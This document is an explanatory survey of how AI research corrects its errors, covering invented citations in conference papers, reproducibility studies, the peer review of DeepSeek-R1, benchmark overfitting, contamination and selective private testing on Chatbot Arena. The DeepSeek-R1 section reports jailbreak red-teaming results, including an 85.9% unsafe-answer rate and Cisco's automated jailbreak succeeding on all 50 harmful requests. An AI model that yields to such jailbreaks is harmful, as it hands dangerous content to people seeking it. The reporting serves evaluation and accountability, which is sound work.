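No major conference appears to have adopted it, though NeurIPS has come nearest. NeurIPS announced in *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has invited people to reproduce published results since 2018, would become an official track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept a study before it can enter the track, and the study doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The track welcomes failed reproductions,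 but only of papers published since 2025, so neither of the contested award papers would qualify.

NeurIPS also let authors label a main-track submission "Negative Results" in 2026. One of the two examples in its guidance, NeurIPS (2026), is a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. Neither example is meant to refute a particular paper, and the label requires a high level of originality, which a correction to someone else's table would be unlikely to meet.

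### Invented references in accepted papers

An audit checks every paper in a group for the same fault, so it avoids the selection bias of relying on famous cases. The easiest fault to check for is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, an error language models often make.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted about 740,000 references and kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues. It then searched four databases for each title and flagged the reference if it found no title at least 90% similar. The researchers checked the flagged papers by hand and counted a reference as invented if they couldn't find the work anywhere, or if the closest match differed in at least two details, such as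 the title and the authors.

The software flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 contained an invented reference. Most of the other flags came from scanning errors and imperfect matching. A conference that rejected papers based on these flags alone would usually be wrong. When the software flagged four or more references in one paper, it was right roughly three-quarters of the time.

| Part of the conference | Papers with an invented reference, 2024 | 2025 |
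|---|---|---|
| Main programme | 0.25% | 1.89% |
| Findings (accepted, but not for the main programme) | 0.22% | 2.24% |
| Workshops | 0.33% | 4.03% |
| All papers, including smaller tracks | 0.28% | 2.59% |

These are minimum figures, because the search skipped references to most other venues. The rate rose about ninefold in a year and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of 2025. Workshops, which are usually less selective, had the highest rate in 2025. This might be because the main programme has stricter reviewers, or because more careful authors are more likely to get into it, whatever the reviewers notice.

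GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, checked papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers they scanned, or about 1%. At least 13 came from a single paper. NeurIPS had accepted 5,290 papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Some of the references are absurd, with authors named "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". Others are closer to ordinary carelessness, such as one that cites a real paper but leaves out two authors, adds someone who wasn't an author and names the wrong conference.

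GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, although anyone can look up the references it lists. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the teams searched differently and used different criteria to tell invented references from badly garbled ones.

An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. Sakai and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove a language model wrote the text either, since authors can copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. It does show that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked the reference up, but reviewers have never routinely looked up every reference. The sudden rise is better evidence of a change in how authors write than of a decline in reviewing. Neither audit counted the invented references that reviewers caught, so neither gives a detection rate. Software could also remove invented references from both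 preprints and conference papers before anyone reads them.

### Counting scientific mistakes

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a system built on a language model to search papers from leading AI venues for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures in tables. Experts checked a sample of its findings and confirmed most of them. Recently published papers contained more of these mistakes than earlier ones, though most of the mistakes were minor.

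This is one of the few measurements that bear directly on whether AI research has got worse over time, because the same system read papers from different years. The result could mean that reviewers are catching fewer mistakes or that authors are submitting more, perhaps because papers now have longer appendices with more formulas to get wrong. Running the system on both the submitted and published versions of each paper would help to separate these explanations.

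Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, surveyed a more damaging error called data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a team wants to predict a disease from 10,000 measurements of each patient. It uses all its patients to pick the 20 most informative measurements, then sets some patients aside for testing. The test patients have already influenced the model, so it will probably do worse on new patients than the test suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in many sciences that use machine learning. In political science, complex models had seemed to predict civil wars better than older statistical methods, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

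Much of this work had passed review in other fields, where reviewers may know their subject, such as a disease or a war, better than the method. The survey relied on errors that researchers in each field had already reported. It shows that leakage is widespread but doesn't measure the share of papers affected, because a field where nobody has looked for leakage will appear to have none.

### Influential papers that conferences rejected

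The usual evidence that reviewers turn away good work is a list of famous rejections. NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper on knowledge distillation, now a standard way to train a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR rejected a paper on distributed Shampoo, an efficient optimiser that later won a competition for training algorithms. NeurIPS also rejected a paper on the safety training of language models the year before it became ICLR's 2025 best paper. The paper's senior author said its key contributions hadn't changed significantly in between.

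Schaeffer and colleagues took all three cases from social media posts by researchers whose papers were rejected. NeurIPS normally keeps rejections confidential, so outsiders can't see what the reviewers objected to or whether their objections were valid for the version they read. Shampoo's reviewers also couldn't have taken the competition into account, because it happened later. The paper that introduced the Adam optimiser is also on the list, but ICLR reversed its own rejection and published it.

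ICLR's public records allow a broader check. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) matched conference decisions to Google Scholar citation counts, and its data include 17,379 papers that ICLR rejected. The rejected papers had a median of 1 citation, compared with 12 for papers accepted as posters, but one rejected paper had 19,629. Multiplying each group's average by its size suggests that rejected papers received about a fifth of all citations in the ICLR data. The most cited submission to ICLR 2024, with 3,106 citations, was a paper on the object detector YOLOv6 that its authors had withdrawn.

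These numbers are rough. The analysis recorded missing citation counts as −1 and seems to have included them in the averages, which would explain why papers rejected by ICML averaged below zero. Many rejected papers will have later appeared at another conference, so some of their citations are to work that did pass review. Acceptance also brings readers, which widens the citation gap between accepted and rejected papers even if reviewers chose no better than chance.

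A list of famous rejections can't show how often reviewers reject important work, because it leaves out the important papers they accepted. If a conference rejected 30 landmark papers, its reviewers missed half of them if it received 60, but only 3% if it received 1,000. The NeurIPS consistency experiments suggest that many good papers get rejected at least once, so we should expect a long list even if reviewers do better than chance. Calculating a rate would require defining an important paper in advance, without using citations that acceptance may have helped to attract, and then looking up the decision on every submission that fits.

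## Comparisons and replications of reviewed and unreviewed work

If peer review removes errors, papers should improve between the preprint and the published version, and reviewed work should hold up better than unreviewed work in replication attempts. Biomedical researchers have checked the first prediction on large sets of papers. AI has one unusually well-documented example, DeepSeek-R1. Several studies have also tried to replicate AI papers, but they mostly tested work that had already passed review, so they provide little evidence about the second prediction.

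### Preprints and journal versions in biomedicine

*Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Carneiro et al., 2020) measured the share of recommended details that each paper reported. It first compared 76 preprints with 76 unrelated journal articles, and the articles reported 5.0 percentage points more of the details. It then compared 56 other preprints with their own journal versions, and the journal versions reported 4.7 points more. The second comparison is more informative because the same people wrote both versions. On a list of 20 details, either gap is about one more detail per paper.

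A paper can report everything it should and still be wrong. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared more than 180 preprints from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes left the main message intact.

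In *Comparing published scientific journal articles to their pre-print versions*, Klein and colleagues (2019) used software to compare the preprint and published texts of thousands of papers from arXiv and bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and found that the text generally changed very little. Text similarity is the weakest of the three measures, because a paper whose main result fell from 80% to 60% during review would count as almost unchanged.

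Small changes between a preprint and its published version could mean that authors post papers that are already nearly finished, or that reviewers miss most of what is wrong with them. Comparing versions can't show which explanation is right, because an error that survives review appears in both versions. These studies also leave out preprints that no journal published, which probably include many of the worst.

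The results may not transfer to AI, where conferences do most of the reviewing. Conference review probably changes papers less, because a journal can send a paper back for revision several times, whereas NeurIPS decides without seeing a revised paper. The important details also differ, since a medical checklist covers how researchers assigned patients to treatments, while an AI result may depend on a learning rate or a line in the scoring code.

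### What changed in the DeepSeek-R1 paper

DeepSeek's paper describes two language models trained to solve problems step by step. R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning. It attempted mathematics and coding problems, and software rewarded it for correct final answers. R1 went through further stages that made its answers more readable and more useful for other tasks. The company posted the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in January. *Nature* published the reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), eight months later.

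| | Preprint, January 2025 | *Nature* version, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1's scores in the main results | 21 scores | The same 21 scores |
| R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| Mathematics exam held after R1's release | None | 75% on AIME 2025 |
| Removal of test questions from training data | Not described | Described, with its limits |
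| Cost of training R1 from the base model | Not given | $294,000 |
| Results of safety tests | None | Several sets, including attacks |

The R1 headline scores that made the preprint famous didn't change in the peer-reviewed *Nature* version. That doesn't prove them right, since reviewers seldom rerun a model. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 did rise, by the equivalent of about two questions out of 30. The *Nature* version discloses that DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers late in training. Performance then jumped, and training continued for about 2,200 more steps, so the higher score may simply come from a later stage of training.

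*Nature* published the reviewers' reports and DeepSeek's replies alongside *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story, DeepSeek responded to the comments by describing the model in less human terms, clarifying technical details such as the kinds of training data, and adding information about safety. Most of the new material is in the paper's 83-page supplement.

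### Had the model seen the answers?

The training data matter because of how R1-Zero learned. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the rewards for the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Answers with a positive *A*ᵢ become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose four answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A*ᵢ is about 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

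The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If the base model had learned worked solutions from its training data, reinforcement learning might explain less of R1's success.

According to the supplement, DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of the training data by removing any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution. This eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that this method can't catch reworded questions and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. AIME 2024 took place early that year, months before the base model's data ended in July, so the training data may also include reworded versions of its questions.

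The new exam, AIME 2025, is better evidence because it took place after DeepSeek had released R1. R1 scored 75% on it, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one question on the 15 that DeepSeek used. A model that had mostly memorised the older exam should have done much worse on the new one. The preprint already contained some evidence of this kind, since many of its coding problems dated from after July 2024, but the new exam tests the paper's best-known result more directly.

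A related dispute was whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told reviewers that R1 hadn't copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model included many answers written by them. Reviewers couldn't check this account because DeepSeek didn't publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the method worked well without such copying. He could draw on those attempts because DeepSeek had published its work before review.

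### A safety result that arrived late

The preprint mentions training R1 to avoid harmful answers but gives no safety test results. In the supplement, DeepSeek reports how R1 and other models responded to dangerous questions, asked directly or combined with one of 2,232 "jailbreak" prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
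|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

At least some of these tests were done after the January preprint, because they included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later. The results favour review, since DeepSeek published an embarrassing number that it had not included in the preprint. But the filter runs only on DeepSeek's service, so people who download the model don't get it, and the model had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September.

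The article presents R1's safety more favorably than the supplement does. Guo and colleagues warn that jailbreaks can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, but they describe its built-in safety as moderate and comparable with GPT-4o's. That description fits the tests in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but not the jailbreak test, in which R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o.

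Outsiders had found the problem much sooner. At the end of January 2025, researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, reported that an automated jailbreak had worked on R1 for all 50 harmful requests they tried. They could test it within days because DeepSeek had released the model. Peer review eventually led to a larger test with more comparisons, but anyone deciding in February whether to build a product on R1 had to rely on unreviewed reports like Cisco's.

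### Claims that survived review

The preprint emphasizes an "aha moment", when R1-Zero stopped partway through a solution, wrote that it had spotted something and started again. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model was learning to rethink. The *Nature* version drops some of the more excited language but keeps the example and a remark about "the power and beauty of RL".

It also adds measurements of R1-Zero's word use during training. R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. Words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. These appear to be raw counts, and R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, which would tend to raise the count of any word.

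Guo and colleagues write that the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But they report in their methods section that answer length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. That change can't explain the growth before that step, but it was an external modification, which contradicts the word "only". Peer review may have helped get this detail into print, but it didn't lead to a correction of the claim.

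Kambhampati had a more basic objection. R1-Zero's reward depends on the final answer and the format, so every step leading to a correct answer gets credit, including dead ends. He told Science News that it would be a delusion to conclude from this training that the model had learned anything about the process of reasoning. He still praised DeepSeek for letting others examine its work.

Readers of the preprint had raised similar doubts months earlier. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., March 2025) reported that DeepSeek's base model already produced "aha" passages before any reinforcement learning, and that a bias in the training algorithm makes answers longer, especially wrong ones. Researchers using the method could use both findings before *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper.

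Some critics thought the reviewers should have demanded more. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post about a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, complains that DeepSeek disclosed how many mathematics and coding problems it used but not where the data came from, whether they were biased or who held the copyright. It also objects that DeepSeek used only fixed safety tests, although real attackers adapt, and that the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible for harmful output. The complaint about data is the most relevant to self-correction, because nobody outside the company can repeat R1's training exactly or search its data for test questions.

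### Nature's case for reviewing AI models

Nature's *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial published with the paper, urged other companies to submit their models for review. It argued that information in a technical report flows only from the company to its readers, while in peer review outside experts can ask questions and an independent editor oversees the exchange. The editorial also presented review as a protection against companies choosing benchmarks that flatter their models, and against hype more generally.

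R1 supports the argument that reviewers' questions can prompt developers to disclose more. DeepSeek had eight months to publish safety results on its own, but they appeared after reviewers asked for them. However, *Nature* has an interest in attracting such papers, and DeepSeek was not typical, because it volunteered for review of a model that anyone could already download. The case is also weaker evidence that review keeps up with new models, because DeepSeek replaced the reviewed model with an updated R1 in May 2025, four months before the paper appeared in September.

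By then, other researchers had built a great deal on the preprint. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might in some way have inspired nearly all of that year's research on reinforcement learning in language models. If the central result had been false, a correction in September would have come too late for most of that work. The result held up. The best evidence came from the groups that reused the method, since none of the reviewers retrained the model.

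### Replications of AI papers

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 by writing his own code from their descriptions. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he reports succeeding with 162, or 63.5%. Neither the type of venue nor the year of publication made a significant difference. Clear writing helped, as did stating the settings used in the experiments. Raff asked authors for help with 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and only one of the other 24.

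The result for publication year is one of the few measurements that cover the periods both before and after arXiv became popular in computer science. It suggests that AI papers didn't become harder to reproduce as preprints spread, at least up to 2017. But Raff chose papers that interested him, and a failure to reproduce one might have been his own mistake.

Gundersen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 30 highly cited studies, using the original code and data where they could. They abandoned eight because they could not get access to the data or hardware. Of the other 22, they fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared both code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data.

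Those percentages represent six of seven papers and five of 15. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 3% of the time. How well the code was documented didn't seem to matter, but how well the data was documented did.

Raff, by contrast, found no significant link between success and whether the authors had released code. The two results are compatible, because Raff avoided using the authors' code and Gundersen's team ran it. Together they suggest that shared code makes a result much easier to obtain again, but isn't a reliable sign that the paper describes the method well enough to rebuild it. Shared code is an even weaker sign that the claim is true, since rerunning it repeats any bugs.

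Open code is also a poor predictor of whether a paper will pass review. Lin and colleagues found that 79.7% of computer science preprints with open code were eventually published, compared with about 77% of all the preprints in their study, though they called the 79.7% figure strong evidence of a link between open code and publication. The real difference may be larger, because the preprints with code were probably more recent and had less time to pass review.

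Conferences can nevertheless get authors to share more. In 2019, NeurIPS asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist and encouraged them to submit code. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Pineau and colleagues report that about 75% of accepted papers came with code that year, up from less than half the year before. The conference also invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers, but the programme didn't test unreviewed ones, so it can't show whether accepted papers are more reliable. The programme suggests that review can help a field correct its errors even if reviewers miss most of them, because authors who want their papers accepted will give later readers more to check.

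### Too few runs to tell

In a paper that won an award at NeurIPS, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticized reinforcement learning research for a weakness that open code doesn't fix. Training involves chance, so the same program can score very differently from one run to the next. Because every run costs money, researchers often ran each method only a few times, then reported the average or median score as if it were exact.

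*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* ran several well-known methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games. It found that many of the published comparisons had used too few runs to establish which method was better. Some papers' scores also weren't comparable with others', for example because they reported the best result reached during training instead of the final one.

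A simplified example shows how much the number of runs matters. Suppose two methods each have scores that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With *n* runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

10 × √(2 / *n*)

With five runs the error is 6.3 points, so a new method that seems 5 points better may be no better. The error falls to 1.4 points with 100 runs, which makes a 5-point gain convincing. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible values, and averaging only the middle half of the runs so that a few extreme scores don't skew the result.

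Most of the papers they examined had passed review at leading conferences. Their study didn't compare these with unreviewed papers, but it shows that reviewers across a subfield accepted the same statistical weakness for years. Reviewers could have noticed it from the number of runs each paper reported, but many probably used equally few runs in their own work. A preprint's readers would have had the same habits.

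### Replication by AI agents

Replication used to take weeks of skilled work, which is one reason the studies above are small. AI agents (language models that can write and run programs by themselves) have greatly reduced part of that work. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can install a paper's code, run it and find the right numbers in the output, using 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The best agent in 2024 completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 95% after Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, corrected grading errors, and he declared the benchmark solved.

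*PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is closer to what Raff did. An agent gets one of 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and has to write the code from scratch and rerun the experiments. The benchmark splits this work into 8,316 small requirements, which OpenAI drew up with the papers' authors. The best agent in the original tests, in early 2025, earned 21% of the available credit, which understates what current models can do.

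Neither benchmark compares reviewed with unreviewed work. *PaperBench* uses only papers accepted at ICML, and *CORE-Bench* uses only papers whose code was known to run. A low score therefore reflects the agent's limits more than the papers' faults. *PaperBench* also gives credit for matching the published findings, so an agent that correctly found a result to be wrong would lose marks.

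## Benchmarks and leaderboards as a check on claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their scores. Donoho's argument that AI research can check its own results depends partly on such tests. AI researchers have relied on shared tests since the late 1980s, which may be one reason they felt able to use unreviewed papers. There is good evidence that the tests worked through the 2010s. Language models have since made high scores harder to interpret.

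### How scores came to settle arguments

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace benchmarking to a period when AI researchers couldn't settle their disputes. They drew on 45 interviews, archives and a count of topics in 90,000 papers. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the field was split into rival schools with different ideas of what intelligence was. Researchers tested their theories on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks, and rarely showed that the results carried over to harder problems. DARPA, the US military research agency that paid for much of the work, gave leading laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Some of its managers lacked the expertise to assess what they were funding, and judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

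In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a contest in which teams would build systems to transcribe speech. The grant would go to whoever got the most words right on recordings that no team had heard before, and every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily. Counting correct words was a crude measure because it treated every word as equally important, but it settled a question that people had debated for years.

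Koch and Peterson call this formal evaluation and contrast it with the "organic" evaluation found in most sciences. In organic evaluation, a few reviewers approve a claim for publication, and other scientists decide over the following years whether to build on it. They weigh accuracy against cost, simplicity, explanatory power and other qualities, and nobody can predict when they will reach a verdict. Formal evaluation gives an immediate result, but someone has to choose the task, and the score usually measures a single quality.

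A shared test can replace a reviewer for checking whether one system outscores another, but not for checking an explanation of why, because the score is the same whether the explanation is right or wrong.

Another advantage of DARPA's contests over most papers was that each team tuned its own system. Researchers writing a paper usually run their rivals' methods as well as their own, and have less reason to tune the rivals' carefully. Keller Jordan made this kind of complaint about the Sophia optimiser. A contest can also show the value of a method that reviewers rejected, as happened with distributed Shampoo.

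At first, reviewers considered other qualities alongside accuracy. Papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could earn credit without setting a record. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by more than ten percentage points. Researchers found they could keep raising scores with bigger networks and more data, and work on other approaches stagnated.

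Koch and Peterson report that a record benchmark score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major conferences. Researchers who go through peer review therefore pursue benchmark scores too, partly because reviewers expect them. Koch and Peterson also argue that peer review becomes optional in a field that values one measurable quality, and note that OpenAI submits its papers only occasionally. In a later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they add that large neural networks are so opaque that peers found it harder to judge them by anything other than benchmarks. Their history can't establish how much benchmarking contributed to the field's progress, because computing power and the supply of data grew enormously in the same years.

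Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht criticized deep learning while accepting an award at NeurIPS in 2017, comparing it to alchemy because people could make it work without understanding it. Yann LeCun replied that avoiding effective methods until a theory explains them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Neither side showed whether benchmark scores were reliable.

### New photographs for an old test

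Statistics gave good reasons to distrust benchmarks. Suppose a team tries 100 settings and keeps the one that scores highest on the test. Part of its lead is luck with those particular test examples. The next team starts from the winning settings and does the same, so the luck can accumulate, which is called overfitting to the test. Statisticians recommended keeping test data private for that reason, but machine learning researchers published theirs online. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

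In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether ImageNet results hold on new photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and period and paying online workers to confirm what was in them. They then tested a decade's worth of models on 10,000 of the new photographs. Every model did worse, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%.

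They divided the drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = overfitting to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance could account for only about one point with so many photographs. To separate the other two, they compared older models with newer ones. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more, because their designers had benefited from more years of trial and error on the same test. In fact they lost slightly less. In percentage points, the relationship was roughly

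new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A gain of one point on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one, and the models finished in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues also recovered nearly the original scores by using only the easiest of their candidate photographs, so the new test was probably just a little harder.

ImageNet scores could be trusted to rank methods, but not as exact measures of accuracy. A paper that reported beating an earlier method was probably right, but a comparison with human performance was less reliable because small choices about which photographs to include could change a score as much as five years of progress had.

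Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, offered a cleaner comparison. It splits each contest's test data in two, usually at random. Entrants see their score on the public part each time they submit, and their scores on the private part decide the winner after the contest ends. Anyone who overfits to the public part should do worse on the private one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for gaps between public and private scores in 120 contests, one of which had received 35,247 entries.

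They found very few. Even among the top tenth of entries in the four busiest contests scored by accuracy, the two scores differed by only about one percentage point. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps on average, but each had a flawed test. One had only 90 public examples, and another used brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

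The two studies are strong evidence that rivals can compete on a shared test for years without ruining it. They aren't fully independent, since everyone who worked on the ImageNet study also worked on the Kaggle one. Both also covered systems that sort examples into categories and were trained on data deliberately kept separate from the test, whereas language models learn from whatever their developers collect, which may include the test itself.

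### When a model may have seen the answers

A large language model learns from trillions of words, many of them from the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers. If its training data contain a test's questions, the model may have memorized the answers. This problem, called contamination, can distort scores far more than choosing settings by trial and error does.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects some of the evidence of contamination. Searches have found an overlap of more than 45% on question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden answers from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time, well above chance. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and neither figure measures how much contamination raised any model's score, because a model may not retain a question from its training data, or might have answered it correctly anyway.

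A better check compares a model's scores on old questions with its scores on similar questions written after its training. DeepSeek-R1 passed this check, but the result is reassuring only about one model and one exam. Outsiders need new questions for most other commercial models too, because they can't search the training data.

New questions can be unfair in other ways. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, kept only questions that five particular models got wrong. Suppose models A and B each know the answers to half the questions in a subject, but not the same half. On a test containing only questions that A got wrong, A will score close to zero and B much higher, even though they know the same amount. A newer model can therefore appear to have overtaken those five partly because of how the organisers chose the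 questions.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using a formula much like the one for ranking chess players. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400))

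A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests between 243 models and found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. NeurIPS accepted the study later that year. The conference abstract attributes the 27 versions to "one provider" and adds that the model this provider made public ranked second.

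Private testing can raise a score even if every variant is equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points. The highest of 27 such scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so a company that publishes only that one will overstate its model's score by about 20 points on average.

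| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement if only the best score is published |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 20-point gap normally represents a difference in quality that few users would notice, but it can change a model's rank. Two identical copies of one model scored only 17 points apart, yet four other models ranked between them.

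### The operators' reply

The Arena's operators dispute the size of the effect. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a company that tests 50 variants gains only about 11 points once there are 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as more votes come in. Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another. LMArena rightly objects that the spread of scores in the simulation was an arbitrary choice. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 20 equal variants would gain only about 19 points.

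LMArena's own figure fits the calculation above fairly well once its larger number of votes is taken into account. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known, the standard error of its score after *n* votes is about 347 / √*n*, or 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. At 3,000 votes, the highest score among 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high, and the highest among 27 about 13.

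New votes also shrink the error, but only gradually if the site averages them with the old ones. Suppose a company picks the best of 27 variants after 1,200 votes on each, and the winner then gets 2,000 more. The overstatement in its score falls from 20 points to 20 × 1,200 / 3,200, or 7.5. Counting only votes cast after the company chose would remove the error.

LMArena used to publish a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. In its reply, LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the model's developer had tested more than ten variants at once.

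LMArena also argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that takes LMArena's side, distinguishes choosing a better model from choosing a luckier score. In practice a company does both. Suppose the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 measured scores will then be about 28 points above the average variant, and on average half of that lead will be real. The company will have found a better model, but the model's published score will still be about 14 points too high.

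Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained that LMArena's first response ignored the cherry-picking. He wrote that if a company can quietly drop its other scores, the public also loses useful information about how well the company builds models. LMArena says that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Several of the researchers behind the criticism work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and LMArena has an interest in defending its leaderboard.

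A company that runs its own model for the Arena also receives every prompt visitors send to that model, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that scores in the Arena itself would rise as much. The experiment still suggests that a company can make its model better at what Arena visitors ask for without making it much better at anything else.

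### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

An honest score can also mislead if the benchmark lacks construct validity, that is, if a high score on it isn't good evidence of the ability people use it to measure. The mathematics exam AIME, for example, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

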